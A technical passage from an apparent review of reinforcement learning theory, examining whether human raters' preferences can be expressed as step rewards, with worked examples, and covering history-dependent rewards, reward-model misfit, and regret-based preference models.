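An additive reward can partly imitate this preference. A penalty of 2 for the injury gives the right score to every day that ends with the concert. It gives the injured museum day 0 instead of 1, but the ranking of the four days stays the same. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) proves a related result for processes that never end. If preferences satisfy a set of rationality axioms, an ordinary reward with a fixed discount can match the utility of the best policy from every state, but it may misjudge worse policies.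 Choosing the penalty of 2 also required knowing that the best afternoon was worth 4, so a designer who has to learn that value from raters can't set the penalty in advance.

### Path-obliviousness

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's strictest axiom, path-obliviousness, describes preferences that depend only on the result, as in chess, freestyle swimming and tennis. They contrast these with gymnastics, figure skating and diving, where the performance itself matters. Under the axiom, if we swap the two trajectories a rater is comparing within a gamble for any other two that end in the same states, the rater's choice must stay the same, even if the new trajectories start somewhere else.

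The utility of a trajectory is then φ(end) − φ(start), where φ, called a potential, assigns a number to each state. The proof uses two consequences of path-obliviousness. Utilities add up along a route (additivity), and any two routes with the same start and end are equally good. We can therefore pick a starting state from which the agent can reach all the others, and define φ of each state as the utility of any route to it. By additivity, the utility of going from s to s′ is φ(s′) − φ(s).

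The shelf rater's preference depends only on where the item starts and ends, but that isn't enough to make it additive. The axiom also requires that the better place to end doesn't depend on the start, and in the shelf example it does. Under a potential, AA and BB would both score 0, because they end where they began. AB and BA would have opposite scores, so one of them would score at least as well as a correct return.

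### Why verdicts on the reward hypothesis differ

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to the grammar of a language and preferences to its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing until we say how rewards combine and what ranking they should produce. Researchers have made these choices differently, which explains most of their apparent disagreement about the reward hypothesis. Besides the two papers above from 2021 and 2022, the main works are *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023), *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023), and *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024).

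| Work | What counts as a goal | Rewards allowed | Can they express the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | A preference between lotteries over finite trajectories | Step rewards, simply added | Only if it meets the four axioms and additivity |
| Bowling and colleagues | A preference between lotteries over histories of observations and actions | Step rewards, with a discount from 0 to 1 that can vary by transition | Only if it meets the four axioms and temporal γ-indifference |
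| Abel and colleagues | A set of acceptable policies, or a ranking of policies or trajectories | Step rewards with one fixed discount | Not always, for any of these kinds of goal |
| Skalse and Abate | A ranking of all memoryless policies | Step rewards with one fixed discount | Rarely, for the three classes of task they study |
| Pitis | A preference between futures, each a starting state and a policy | Step rewards with a discount that can vary by state and action | Not in general, when goals with different discounts are combined |

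The hypothesis is easiest to defend if a goal is a single memoryless policy for the agent to follow. A reward of 1 for each action the policy would take, and −1 for any other, makes that policy optimal. Skalse and Abate consider this definition of a goal too weak, because agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones. The definition also doesn't cover the shelf example, because the policy the rater wants isn't memoryless.

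Bowling and colleagues replace memorylessness and additivity with a single axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It requires that a transition t scale the strength of every later preference by the same factor γ(t), between 0 and 1. Their Markov Reward Theorem establishes that a preference meets this axiom and the original four exactly when its utility has the form

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

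where h is the rest of the history. If γ(t) is 1 everywhere, the axiom is equivalent to additivity. If γ(t) may be any non-negative number, it is equivalent to memorylessness, provided that memorylessness also allows events after which nothing matters.

The axiom concerns strengths of preference, but Bowling and colleagues state it using only lotteries. Applied to the injury with a factor of 0.5, it requires the rater to be indifferent between two gambles. The first gives a two-thirds chance of the injured concert day and a one-third chance of the unhurt museum day. The second gives a two-thirds chance of the injured museum day and a one-third chance of the unhurt concert day. Both have an expected score of 2, so the rater is indifferent and satisfies the axiom.

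The injury preference therefore satisfies the reward hypothesis as Bowling and colleagues formulate it, since they count a sum with varying discounts as a sum of rewards. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use the same mathematics, but in their view rewards alone aren't enough for this preference and the agent also needs a multiplier. The two papers differ in substance on preferences in which an event doubles the value of everything after it, such as learning the local language on the first day of a long trip. Such a preference is memoryless, but its multiplier of 2 is outside the range that Bowling and colleagues allow. The 2019 paper by Pitis allows factors above 1, provided that future rewards are still discounted in the long run.

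Bowling and colleagues also point out that the hypothesis becomes trivial if rewards may depend on history, because each step's reward can then be the change in the utility of the history so far. But in general, computing such a reward requires a complete memory of the run.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes the reward hypothesis as settled by this theorem. But the theorem settles only which conditions the hypothesis needs, and whether a particular person's preferences meet them is an empirical question. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) avoids this question by letting a human evaluator's score be any function of the whole trajectory.

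Some failures of the hypothesis come from the choice of goal and have little to do with history. In one counterexample from Abel and colleagues, the designer prefers one of two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. The policies produce identical behaviour, so no reward can separate them. Bowling and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that preferences between policies depend only on what the policies cause to happen.

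In another counterexample, closer to human concerns about consistency, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, but any of the four directions will do. A reward that made all four policies optimal would make every direction a best choice in every square, so wandering about would be optimal too. To find out how common such cases are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, 200 for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

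### Risk, several objectives and different time preferences

Skalse and Abate examine three classes of task that people might reasonably want done. In the first, the agent has several objectives, each with its own step reward. They prove that a single step reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on those objectives only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of them. This excludes ranking policies by their worst objective, by how many targets they reach, or by safety first and speed second. For example, if each action earns one point for either of two residents, and the agent should maximise the smaller total, then whom it should help next depends on whom it has already helped.

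The second class is risk-averse preferences. Many people would take a certain reward of 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually model this by applying a curve to the total, so that each extra point adds less utility than the one before. Skalse and Abate prove that no other step reward can produce the curved total if the discount is fixed and at least 0.5. More precisely, if two step rewards give the same ranking of all possible trajectories, their returns can differ only in zero point and unit. They mention exceptions when the environment limits which trajectories can occur, but designing a reward that works in those cases requires detailed knowledge of the environment.

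Aversion to risk doesn't always require memory, however. If the utility of a finite run is 1 − exp(−G), where G is the undiscounted sum of step rewards, then a step worth r adds a reward of 1 − exp(−r) and multiplies the utility of the remaining steps by exp(−r). For a step worth 1, these are about 0.63 and 0.37. This preference is memoryless in the sense of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, although a fixed discount can't express it. A penalty on the variance of the total can require memory. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the penalty is large enough, the agent should choose whichever number it didn't receive, so it has to remember the first one.

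The third class, which Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, concerns what the agent could do. An example is the instruction to remain able to return to the starting point. In any one environment, a designer can list the states from which return is possible and reward the agent for staying in them. No single step reward works in every environment, because the list changes with the layout. This limit matters only if the designer wants to reuse the same reward in other environments.

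The 2023 paper by Pitis finds that history can matter even when every separate objective has ordinary step rewards. Consider an agent that can work or play at each step. Play is worth 0.5 and its value falls by half with each step of delay, while work is worth 0.3 and loses only a tenth of its value per step. Adding the two discounted totals gives the following values:

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
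| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. But the next day the state and the sums are the same, so playing once more looks best again. An agent that keeps recalculating plays forever and gets the worst value in the table. Pitis proves more generally that no step rewards can combine objectives with arbitrary, differing discounts while satisfying the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, remaining consistent over time, and giving two options equal value whenever they are equal under every objective.

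The remedy is to store an extra number for each objective that tracks how much its weight has shrunk. After one step, the weight of play is 0.5 and that of work is 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more first is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan. The result applies to a robot that serves two people with different degrees of patience, and to one person with mixed motives. Whether the agent should keep following the first day's plan is a separate question, and Pitis argues that it should not follow early preferences forever.

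Several researchers have used more than one reward number. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops the continuity axiom to cover a rater who won't accept any extra risk of disaster, whatever the gain. Its rewards are lists of numbers, in which later entries matter only when earlier ones are tied. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) instead sets a minimum for each of several rewards. This captures a two-state task from Abel and colleagues in which the agent should take a different action in each state. One minimum makes the agent take the second action often enough, and another prevents it from taking that action too often.

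Neither approach solves the shelf example. The lists of Shakerinava and colleagues still require memorylessness. Miura's minimums apply to sums of step rewards, which are the same on average for a robot that returns every item and one that misplaces every item. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of stating a goal, including some that keep track of past events. They find trade-offs throughout and suspect that the most expressive options, such as an arbitrary function of the trajectory, are too hard to optimise in general.

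### Do human raters satisfy the axioms?

Raters sometimes violate completeness, since the system of Christiano and colleagues had to let them say that they couldn't compare two clips. Some may also violate transitivity, in which case no utility function represents their preferences. Continuity seems a reasonable assumption for everyday tasks. Most people accept a small risk of injury for a modest benefit whenever they drive, even though they may say that no such risk is acceptable.

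Independence can fail when a rater sets a limit on an average. Suppose a rater wants the highest average score from a robot that spills at most one drink in ten. A careful robot scores 8 and never spills, while a fast one scores 10 and spills one drink in five, so the rater prefers the careful robot. Now suppose each robot works only half the shifts, and a second careful robot covers the rest. The fast robot's team scores 9 and spills one drink in ten, while the careful robot's team still scores 8. The rater now prefers the fast robot's team, even though the same robot was added to both. Bowling and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that limits on averages can break both independence and continuity.

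A deeper problem is that the axioms concern gambles, while raters usually compare finished clips. The Bradley–Terry model measures the strength of a preference by how often raters choose one clip over the other, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory measures it by the risks a person would accept. The two scales need not agree. Pitis extends the 2023 results to Bradley–Terry-style choice probabilities, but presents this as a practical step and notes that the underlying theory of choice has simple counterexamples.

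Finished clips also leave out what might have happened. If a robot carries a knife past a child without hurting anyone, a rater could judge either the harmless result or the risk. Pitis (2019) objects that judging the risk means guessing how the agent would have behaved if things had gone differently, because the trajectory doesn't contain that information. The same person could then rank the same two clips differently depending on what they believed about the agent. Pitis therefore defines preferences over starting states and policies, although people would find those much harder to compare than videos.

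Memorylessness is the axiom that matters most for whether an agent needs memory, and the peak-end rule violates it. Suppose a rater scores a trajectory by averaging its worst and last moments, and compares two continuations, one with moments of −6 and 0 and the other with two moments of −2. After an earlier moment of −8, the first continuation gives an average of −4 and the second −5, so the rater prefers the first. After an earlier moment of 0, the averages are −3 and −2, so the rater prefers the second.

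Evidence against additivity also comes from outside reinforcement learning. Pitis cites a 2002 review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, which concluded that the standard model of discounted, additive utility "has little empirical support" as a description of how people behave. The review dealt mainly with people's choices about their own futures, so it is only indirect evidence about how they rate robots.

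Researchers could test the axioms on raters with ordinary comparisons. They would show raters pairs of clips that share a beginning and differ only in how they continue, then repeat the comparison with another beginning that leads to the same state. If scores are additive and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the shared beginning cancels out, and raters should choose the first continuation equally often both times. The injury rater would instead choose the concert over the museum 88% of the time for an unhurt tourist and 73% of the time for an injured one. The shelf rater would choose placement on A 73% of the time after a start at A and 27% of the time after a start at B.

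A reversal like the shelf rater's is evidence that the learner needs some record of the past. A change in strength without a reversal is harder to interpret, because it could come from a multiplier or from raters answering less consistently after some beginnings than after others.

Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing people's goals from their behavior. A person's considered goals might satisfy every axiom even if their choices don't. This defends the reward hypothesis as a claim about goals, but it is less help to a reward model, which learns from choices. In the earlier example, Ben's values are additive, since he cares about every moment equally. Step rewards would describe what he wants, but they can't in general fit his answers, which follow the peak-end rule.

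## What goes wrong when a learner assumes step rewards anyway?

When no step rewards fit a rater's judgments, training still fits the reward model as closely as it can, without raising an error. The agent then optimises that closest fit as if it were what the rater wanted. In the shelf example, the closest fit contains no information about the task.

### The reward model averages over histories

Suppose the rater scores each of the four runs once, and a reward model with step rewards fits the scores by least squares. The two runs that end on shelf A score 1 and 0, and so do the two that end on B, so rewarding one placement more than the other doesn't reduce the error. The same is true of the two starts. The best fit therefore gives every run 0.5. Each score is then off by 0.5, so the total squared error is 4 × 0.25 = 1.

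Learning step rewards from comparisons gives the same result. If the learner sees all six pairs of runs equally often, the step rewards with the lowest cross-entropy loss predict a 50% preference for either run in every pair, although the rater prefers a correct run to an incorrect one 73% of the time. The loss is 0.69 per comparison, the same as for guessing, so someone watching the training curve might well conclude that the rater was answering at random.

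Pairing clips more carefully doesn't help. Nayak and colleagues have raters compare clips that share a start, a goal and a layout of obstacles. Such comparisons would raise the reward for placing on shelf A when the items came from A, and lower it by the same amount when they came from B.

The fit also depends on which runs are in the data. If 70% of them start at A and the robot places items at random, placing an item on A scores 0.7 on average and placing it on B scores 0.3. The learned reward is now higher for shelf A, so an agent trained on it puts everything there, even though the rater's preferences haven't changed.

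Early and colleagues measured this kind of error on their treasure tasks. When the treasure gave a reward only after the agent had visited the key, a model with step rewards predicted the total reward of a run with a mean squared error of 7.76, compared with 0.39 for a model with memory. They also swapped labels between runs to simulate unreliable raters. On nearly every measure, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before the model with memory did as badly as the step-reward model trained on perfect labels. They designed these tasks to need memory, so the results show how large the error can get but not how often it occurs.

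### Value estimates have no fixed reward to aim at

Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well from then on. In a Markov decision process, these values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (the average, over possible next states, of the highest Q available there).

The Q-learning algorithm solves this equation by trial and error. After each step, it moves Q(s, a) a little towards the reward the agent just received plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state.

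The same averaging happens without a reward model, even if the agent receives a perfect, history-dependent score directly from the rater at the end of each run. Putting an item on A from the corridor sometimes earns 1 and sometimes 0, so there is no single R(s, a) to put into the equation. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments* (Chandak, Shah and colleagues, 2022) proves that Q-learning still converges if a fixed policy collects the data and the process is statistically stable over time. The values it learns solve a Bellman equation in which R(s, a) is an average over the histories in the data. If a share p of the items come from A and the robot ignores their origin, placing on A gets an average reward of p and placing on B gets 1 − p.

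Chandak and colleagues also show when the error is small. Suppose knowing the full history, instead of just the state, never changes the probability of any next observation by more than ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, the learned values are then within ε / (1 − γ)² of the values an agent with full memory would compute. This guarantee weakens quickly as the agent looks further ahead. For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the error is at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 10. For γ = 0.99, the limit is 100 on a scale from 0 to 100, so it rules out no possible error. In the shelf example, ε is 0.5 if the rater's verdict counts as an observation.

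Agents change their policy as they learn, and many keep training on data from older policies. Han, Ren and colleagues (2021) show in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards* that this can distort value estimates when the reward for several steps arrives as one sum at the end. Suppose a good old policy received 10 early in each run and then chose action x 90% of the time, while a poor one received nothing early on and chose action y 90% of the time. Each contributed half the data. At the last step, y adds 1 to the reward and x adds 0. But runs that end with x average 9 and runs that end with y average 2, because x usually followed a good start. A learner that looks only at the last state and action will therefore prefer x.

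Fresh data don't always fix the problem. In another example from Han and colleagues, half the runs begin at a fork, where the agent can take a left road worth 0.01 or a right road worth 1. The other half begin elsewhere, take an unavoidable loss of 1, and then join the right road, ending with a total of −1. The agent sees only the total at the end of each run. Totals on the right road average at most 0, so the left road looks better. Ignoring discounting, the agent ends up averaging −0.495 instead of 0, even if it started with the best policy. Delay alone causes this failure, because the reward is an ordinary sum of step rewards. A learner that received each step's reward immediately would avoid it.

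Some parts of a standard learner are less affected. Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly, and the simplest of them use the rewards from each run without estimating Q. Kar and colleagues prove that this kind of update still points in the right direction on average when rewards depend on history. Their proof covers memoryless policies as a special case. If only the reward depends on history, the agent's knowledge of how the world responds to its actions is also unaffected. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) uses this fact to learn the transitions separately from the reward.

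### A memoryless policy can't act on the difference

Even a correct policy gradient can't improve the average score in the shelf example if the policy has no memory. Suppose the robot puts items from the corridor on A with probability q. It correctly returns a share q of the items from A and a share 1 − q of those from B, so its average score is q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 0.5 whatever q is.

| Policy | Rater's average score | Average under the fitted step rewards |
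|---|---|---|
| Always use shelf A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Remember the first shelf and return the item | 1 | 0.5 |
| Remember the first shelf and use the other one | 0 | 0.5 |

A robot with memory can score 1, but the fitted rewards give it no incentive to, and a robot with the right reward but no memory cannot score above 0.5. Both the reward model and the policy need the missing information, so the usual fix adds a record of the past to the state that both receive. In experiments by Early and colleagues, agents that received the true reward but saw only the ordinary state performed poorly, which confirms that the policy needs this information.

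The gap can be much wider than 0.5 versus 1. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites a result that, when an agent sees only part of what matters, the best policy can be arbitrarily better than the best fixed rule from observations to actions. Suppose the rater counts a day as a success only if the robot returns all ten of its items. A robot that remembers each item's origin always succeeds, while a memoryless one succeeds on one day in 1,024.

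Memory can matter even when the learner has the right step rewards, as in the earlier example of a final gamble for a thumbs up. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that try to win this kind of approval. If the running total before the gamble is equally likely to be +3 or −3, always gambling and never gambling both win approval 50% of the time. An agent that remembers the total and gambles only when it is behind wins approval 60% of the time.

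### What a ranking of trajectories leaves open

Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, work out how much an agent can lose when step rewards replace a preference over trajectories. They assume only that the preferences form a partial preorder, which means that they are transitive and that every trajectory is at least as good as itself. Two trajectories may tie, or they may be incomparable, like a fast run that scratches the item and a slow one that doesn't. The analysis doesn't require a hidden reward or a formula for how often raters choose each option.

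A utility is compatible with the preferences if it reproduces them exactly. One number per trajectory is enough when the rater can compare every pair. If the rater can't compare some pairs, each trajectory needs several numbers, such as one for speed and one for care. One trajectory is then at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high on every number, so a fast, careless run and a slow, careful run remain incomparable.

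Finding a compatible utility with as few numbers as possible is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can always do it in time polynomial in the number of trajectories. Drago and colleagues give a polynomial-time method that may use more numbers than necessary. It builds several complete rankings that agree with all the rater's preferences but order incomparable pairs differently, then gives each trajectory one score per ranking. Even this method is practical only for small problems, because the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length.

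Even a complete ranking of trajectories doesn't settle which policy is better when outcomes are uncertain. In an example from Drago and colleagues, three trajectories are ranked best, middle and worst. A cautious policy produces the best or the middle one with equal probability. A bold policy produces the best one 80% of the time and the worst one 20% of the time.

| Utilities of best, middle and worst | Cautious policy | Bold policy |
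|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 4, 2, −2 | 3 | 2.8 |

Both sets of utilities rank the trajectories identically but the policies differently. Drago and colleagues therefore define one policy as dominating another only if it does better under every compatible utility. When the ranking of trajectories is complete, this can be tested by checking that the first policy is at least as likely as the second to produce the best trajectory, one of the best two, and so on down the list. The bold policy is more likely to produce the best trajectory (80% against 50%) but less likely to produce one of the best two (80% against 100%), so neither policy dominates.

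Inconsistent raters can provide the missing information. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for step rewards, error-free comparisons reveal only the order of trajectories, while errors that follow the Bradley–Terry model also reveal how far apart they are in value. Under that model, a rater with the first set of utilities would prefer the middle trajectory to the worst 88% of the time, and a rater with the second set 98% of the time. This helps only if the rater's error rates reflect the risks the rater would accept, which they may not.

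### A limit on the loss

To get from a ranking to step rewards, Drago and colleagues choose the utility and the rewards together. For a complete ranking, the unknowns are a score u for each trajectory and a reward for each action in each state at each step. A quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves well, finds the values that minimise

η = the sum, over all trajectories, of (u − the trajectory's total step reward)².

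The best trajectory must score 1 and the worst 0, and each must beat the next one down by at least a small fixed margin. Many utilities fit the same ranking, and the program picks one that is as close to additive as possible. If η is 0, step rewards express the ranking exactly. The program determines each trajectory's total but not the individual rewards, since adding 1 to every first-step reward and subtracting 1 from every second-step reward changes no total. (For the same reason, the paper's formula for the rewards fails when runs have more than one step, because it inverts a matrix that has no inverse. A pseudo-inverse works instead.)

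A policy that is optimal for the fitted rewards then loses at most 2√η compared with the best policy for u. Let δ be the largest error on any one trajectory. Since η includes δ², δ is at most √η. A policy's value is an average of trajectory scores, so its value under the fitted rewards is off by at most δ. The best policy's value can be too low by δ and another policy's too high by δ, so choosing the other policy loses at most 2δ, which is at most 2√η.

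In the shelf example, the two correct runs tie at 1 and the two incorrect runs tie at 0, so the program has no freedom in choosing u. We already know that η is 1. The bound therefore allows a loss of 2, which is no help when scores only range from 0 to 1. Every policy is optimal under the fitted rewards, including the one that always uses the wrong shelf, and that policy loses 1. This is exactly 2δ, because δ is 0.5. (The formal theorem uses a more lenient measure, which compares each best policy with the closest policy that is optimal under the fit. That measure is 0 here, but the proof also covers the worst case.)

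The 2δ version is more useful for larger problems, because η adds up squared errors over all trajectories. With 1,000 trajectories and an error of 0.05 on each, 2√η is about 3.2, while 2δ is 0.1.

### When the approximation is harmless

Step rewards do little harm if their error is small on every trajectory. They can also work well with larger errors if the past never changes which continuation is best. In the earlier example of the injured tourist, the best additive fit is off by 0.25 on each of the four days. It scores the concert 1.5 points higher than the museum whether or not the tourist is hurt, so the agent still chooses the concert.

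The fit causes mistakes only in close decisions about the morning. It subtracts 1.5 points for an injury, although the true loss from an injury before a concert is 2. If the view from the steep path is worth 0.4, the steep path is worth 3.9 and the safe path 4, but the fitted values are 3.775 and 3.75. The agent therefore takes the steep path and loses 0.1.

Han and colleagues tried to describe the harmless cases in general. They first required that if one continuation beats another after some history, it does so after every history of the same length. This isn't quite enough when chance is involved. Suppose three continuations score 3, 2 and 0 after one history, and 10, 2 and 0 after another, so their order is the same. If the agent has to choose between the middle continuation for certain and a coin toss between the other two, the certain option is better after the first history (2 against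 1.5), but the coin toss is better after the second (5 against 2).

Han and colleagues found a counterexample to their condition and proposed a stricter one, which requires the difference between two continuations to be the same after every history. If this holds, some policy that looks only at the state and the time is optimal. The shelf example fails the stricter condition because placing on A is better by 1 after a start at A and worse by 1 after a start at B. The injury example also fails it, with differences of 2 and 1, but the same continuation is better in both cases. A preference can therefore fail the condition and still not need memory.

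History also matters less when one history is much more common than the others. If 95% of the items come from shelf A, a robot that always uses A scores 0.95 without remembering anything.

A good fit to the raters' answers is weaker evidence. Suppose raters see only the last two seconds of each run, from the corridor onwards. They can't tell a correct return from an incorrect one, so their answers don't depend on the first shelf. Step rewards may then fit those answers as well as any model could, even though the robot still puts half the items on the wrong shelf.

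## Are raters remembering the past or looking ahead?

A rater's choices can conflict with the sum of a task's rewards even if the rater ignores the past. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, give the example of an agent that earns 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise. The agent moves towards the goal in one clip and away from it in another, and reaches it in neither. The rewards in each clip sum to 0, but almost anyone would prefer the first clip because they are thinking about what will probably happen after it ends.

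If looking ahead explains most of the partial-return model's errors, those errors are a poor argument for giving reward models a memory.

### Judging the decisions in a clip

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that raters judge how good the decisions in a clip were. Let V\*(s) be the total future reward an agent can expect from state s if it acts as well as possible. Let Q\*(s, a) be the corresponding total when its first action is a. The difference between them is the optimal advantage:

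A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s).

The advantage is 0 for a best action and negative for any other. The segment regret is minus the sum of the advantages in a segment, so it is 0 if every action was a best one and positive otherwise. The preference model then becomes

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret₁ − regret₂)).

When actions have certain results, the values of the states in the middle of the segment cancel out, which leaves

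regret = V\*(start) − (partial return + V\*(end)).

For example, suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Two clips start from the same square, and the robot takes two steps towards the goal in one and two steps away in the other. The partial return is −2 in both, so the usual model predicts an even split. But the robot that moved away has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back, so its regret is 4, while the other robot's is 0. The regret model predicts that 98% of the time, raters choose the clip in which the robot moves towards the goal.

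Knox and colleagues also describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads straight for the wall, but the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car starts out about to crash but escapes with a scrape. Suppose a crash scores −100 and a scrape −5, and that a scrape was the best possible outcome for the second car. The first clip then has the better partial return, 0 against −5, but the second has the better regret, 0 against 100.

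Segment regret also does not account for luck. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and pays 100 once in a thousand draws, so that buying one loses 0.9 on average. A clip of someone buying the winning ticket has a partial return of 99 but a regret of 0.9, and a clip of someone keeping their money has a regret of 0. People may not judge this way, since many would prefer the winning clip. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how researchers ask.

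### Looking ahead doesn't require memory

Segment regret is a sum of step scores, because each advantage depends only on the current state and action. In the robot example, scoring each step towards the goal 0 and each step away −2 produces the same judgement that a rater seems to reach by comparing where the whole clip began with where it ended. A standard reward model can therefore fit a regret-based rater perfectly, as long as it can give each step its advantage instead of its reward in the task. The rater's preferences are still additive, even though the rater isn't adding up the task's own rewards.

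Looking ahead can't explain the rater's preferences in the shelf example. If the state records only the robot's position, putting an item on shelf A from the corridor has the same advantage whichever shelf the item came from. Advantages therefore fail for the same reason as other step scores, and adding the shelf of origin to the state fixes the problem for both.

### What the answers reveal about the best policy

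Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable. If raters followed it and compared every possible pair of segments infinitely often, any reward function that fitted their answers perfectly would have the same optimal policies as the raters' own. The proof relies on the fact that segments made up entirely of optimal actions have zero regret and all others have more, so the top-ranked segments show which actions are optimal in every state.

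The partial-return model doesn't always have this property. Knox and colleagues give three cases in which it fails:

- **Raters who never make errors.** Error-free comparisons reveal only the order of outcomes, as Skalse and colleagues also found, so they can't always show whether a gamble is worth taking.
- **Runs that can end early.** Adding 2 to the reward for every step doesn't affect comparisons between segments of equal length. But it turns a penalty of 1 per step into a bonus of 1 per step, so the agent now does best by never reaching the goal.
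- **Segments of a single step.** Discounting has no effect on these comparisons, so they can't reveal how much the rater cares about later rewards.

Identifiability is an advantage only if people's answers follow the model. The proof assumes that raters can recognise the best action in every state, which is a strong assumption for a task people find difficult.

### The delivery experiment

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The task was a game in which a van crosses a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, hitting a sheep loses 50, and either ends the game. Each move loses 1 point on ordinary road or 2 on brick. Each coin adds 1 point and each roadblock subtracts 1. People learned these values as amounts of money, practised driving the van, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs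 of short clips. After removing people who seemed not to understand the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

Regret predicted people's answers better than partial return did, but neither model predicted them well. On answers held back from fitting, the average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of 57%, and the partial return model 54%, while guessing would give it 50%.

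A second analysis tested more directly whether raters look ahead. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more, as measured by V\*(end) − V\*(start). The rank correlations were at least 0.3. A rater who only added up the rewards within each clip would not show this tendency.

When there were few preferences to learn from, reward functions learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned with the partial-return model. With larger training sets, both models always did well. However, the researchers had collected part of the data specifically to help the partial-return model, which had done worse than driving at random without that data.

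These results are good evidence that people look ahead, but weak evidence that they ignore the past. The van's position determined everything that mattered in the game, and the clips were short, so raters had little to remember. The main comparison was also between two additive models, so it doesn't show how a model with memory would have done on the same answers.

### Raters with mistaken beliefs

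Regret-based learning can get the reward wrong when the rater misunderstands the environment. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a robot looking for treasure on a grid. In one clip it takes one step to the left edge, and in the other it takes two steps towards the treasure. The robot loses 1 point for each step. A rater who wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that leaving on the left brings the robot back on the right, may prefer the first clip. A learner that models the grid correctly, and assumes that the rater does too, will infer that the rater likes the left edge for its own sake.

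Marklund and Van Roy propose scoring a clip by its bootstrapped return instead:

score = partial return + V(end).

Here V(end) is the rater's estimate of the reward still to come, which may be inaccurate. Suppose the mistaken rater expects 9 more points from the left edge and 6 from where the other clip ends. The clips then score −1 + 9 = 8 and −2 + 6 = 4, so the rater prefers the step to the left. The learner fits both the step rewards and V to the answers, so it can attribute this preference to the rater's high estimate at the left edge without changing the step rewards.

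The learner can separate goals from beliefs because rewards count at every step, while V counts only for the final state. If two clips end in the same state, V cancels out and the comparison depends only on their partial returns.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works under two axioms. First, a step reward captures the rater's preferences over endless futures. Second, the rater compares clips by imagining how each would continue, always with the same beliefs about how the agent behaves and the environment responds. Any rewards and values that fit all the rater's choices between clips then rank endless futures correctly, even if the rater's beliefs are false. The first axiom excludes the shelf rater unless the state records where the item came from.

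They tested the method on two simulated raters who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 25-square grid. One rater wrongly believed the robot could pass through walls. The learner recovered the shared goal from either rater's choices, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce its typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when both clips in each pair ended in the same state. Asking people for 15,000 comparisons on such a small grid is impractical, so with human raters the method would need pairs like these or some way of generalising across states.

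The bootstrapped model also works for raters who add up rewards without looking ahead, because V can be 0 everywhere. It doesn't help if raters judge by regret and have false beliefs. Their mistakes then affect the score of every step, and none of the three models recovers their goals.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

If raters judge by regret, the standard method learns an advantage for each step and treats it as a reward. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) show that this mistake is harmless if the learned advantages are exact. In every state, an optimal action earns 0 and any other action earns a negative reward. The highest possible total is therefore 0, which an agent gets by taking an optimal action at every step.

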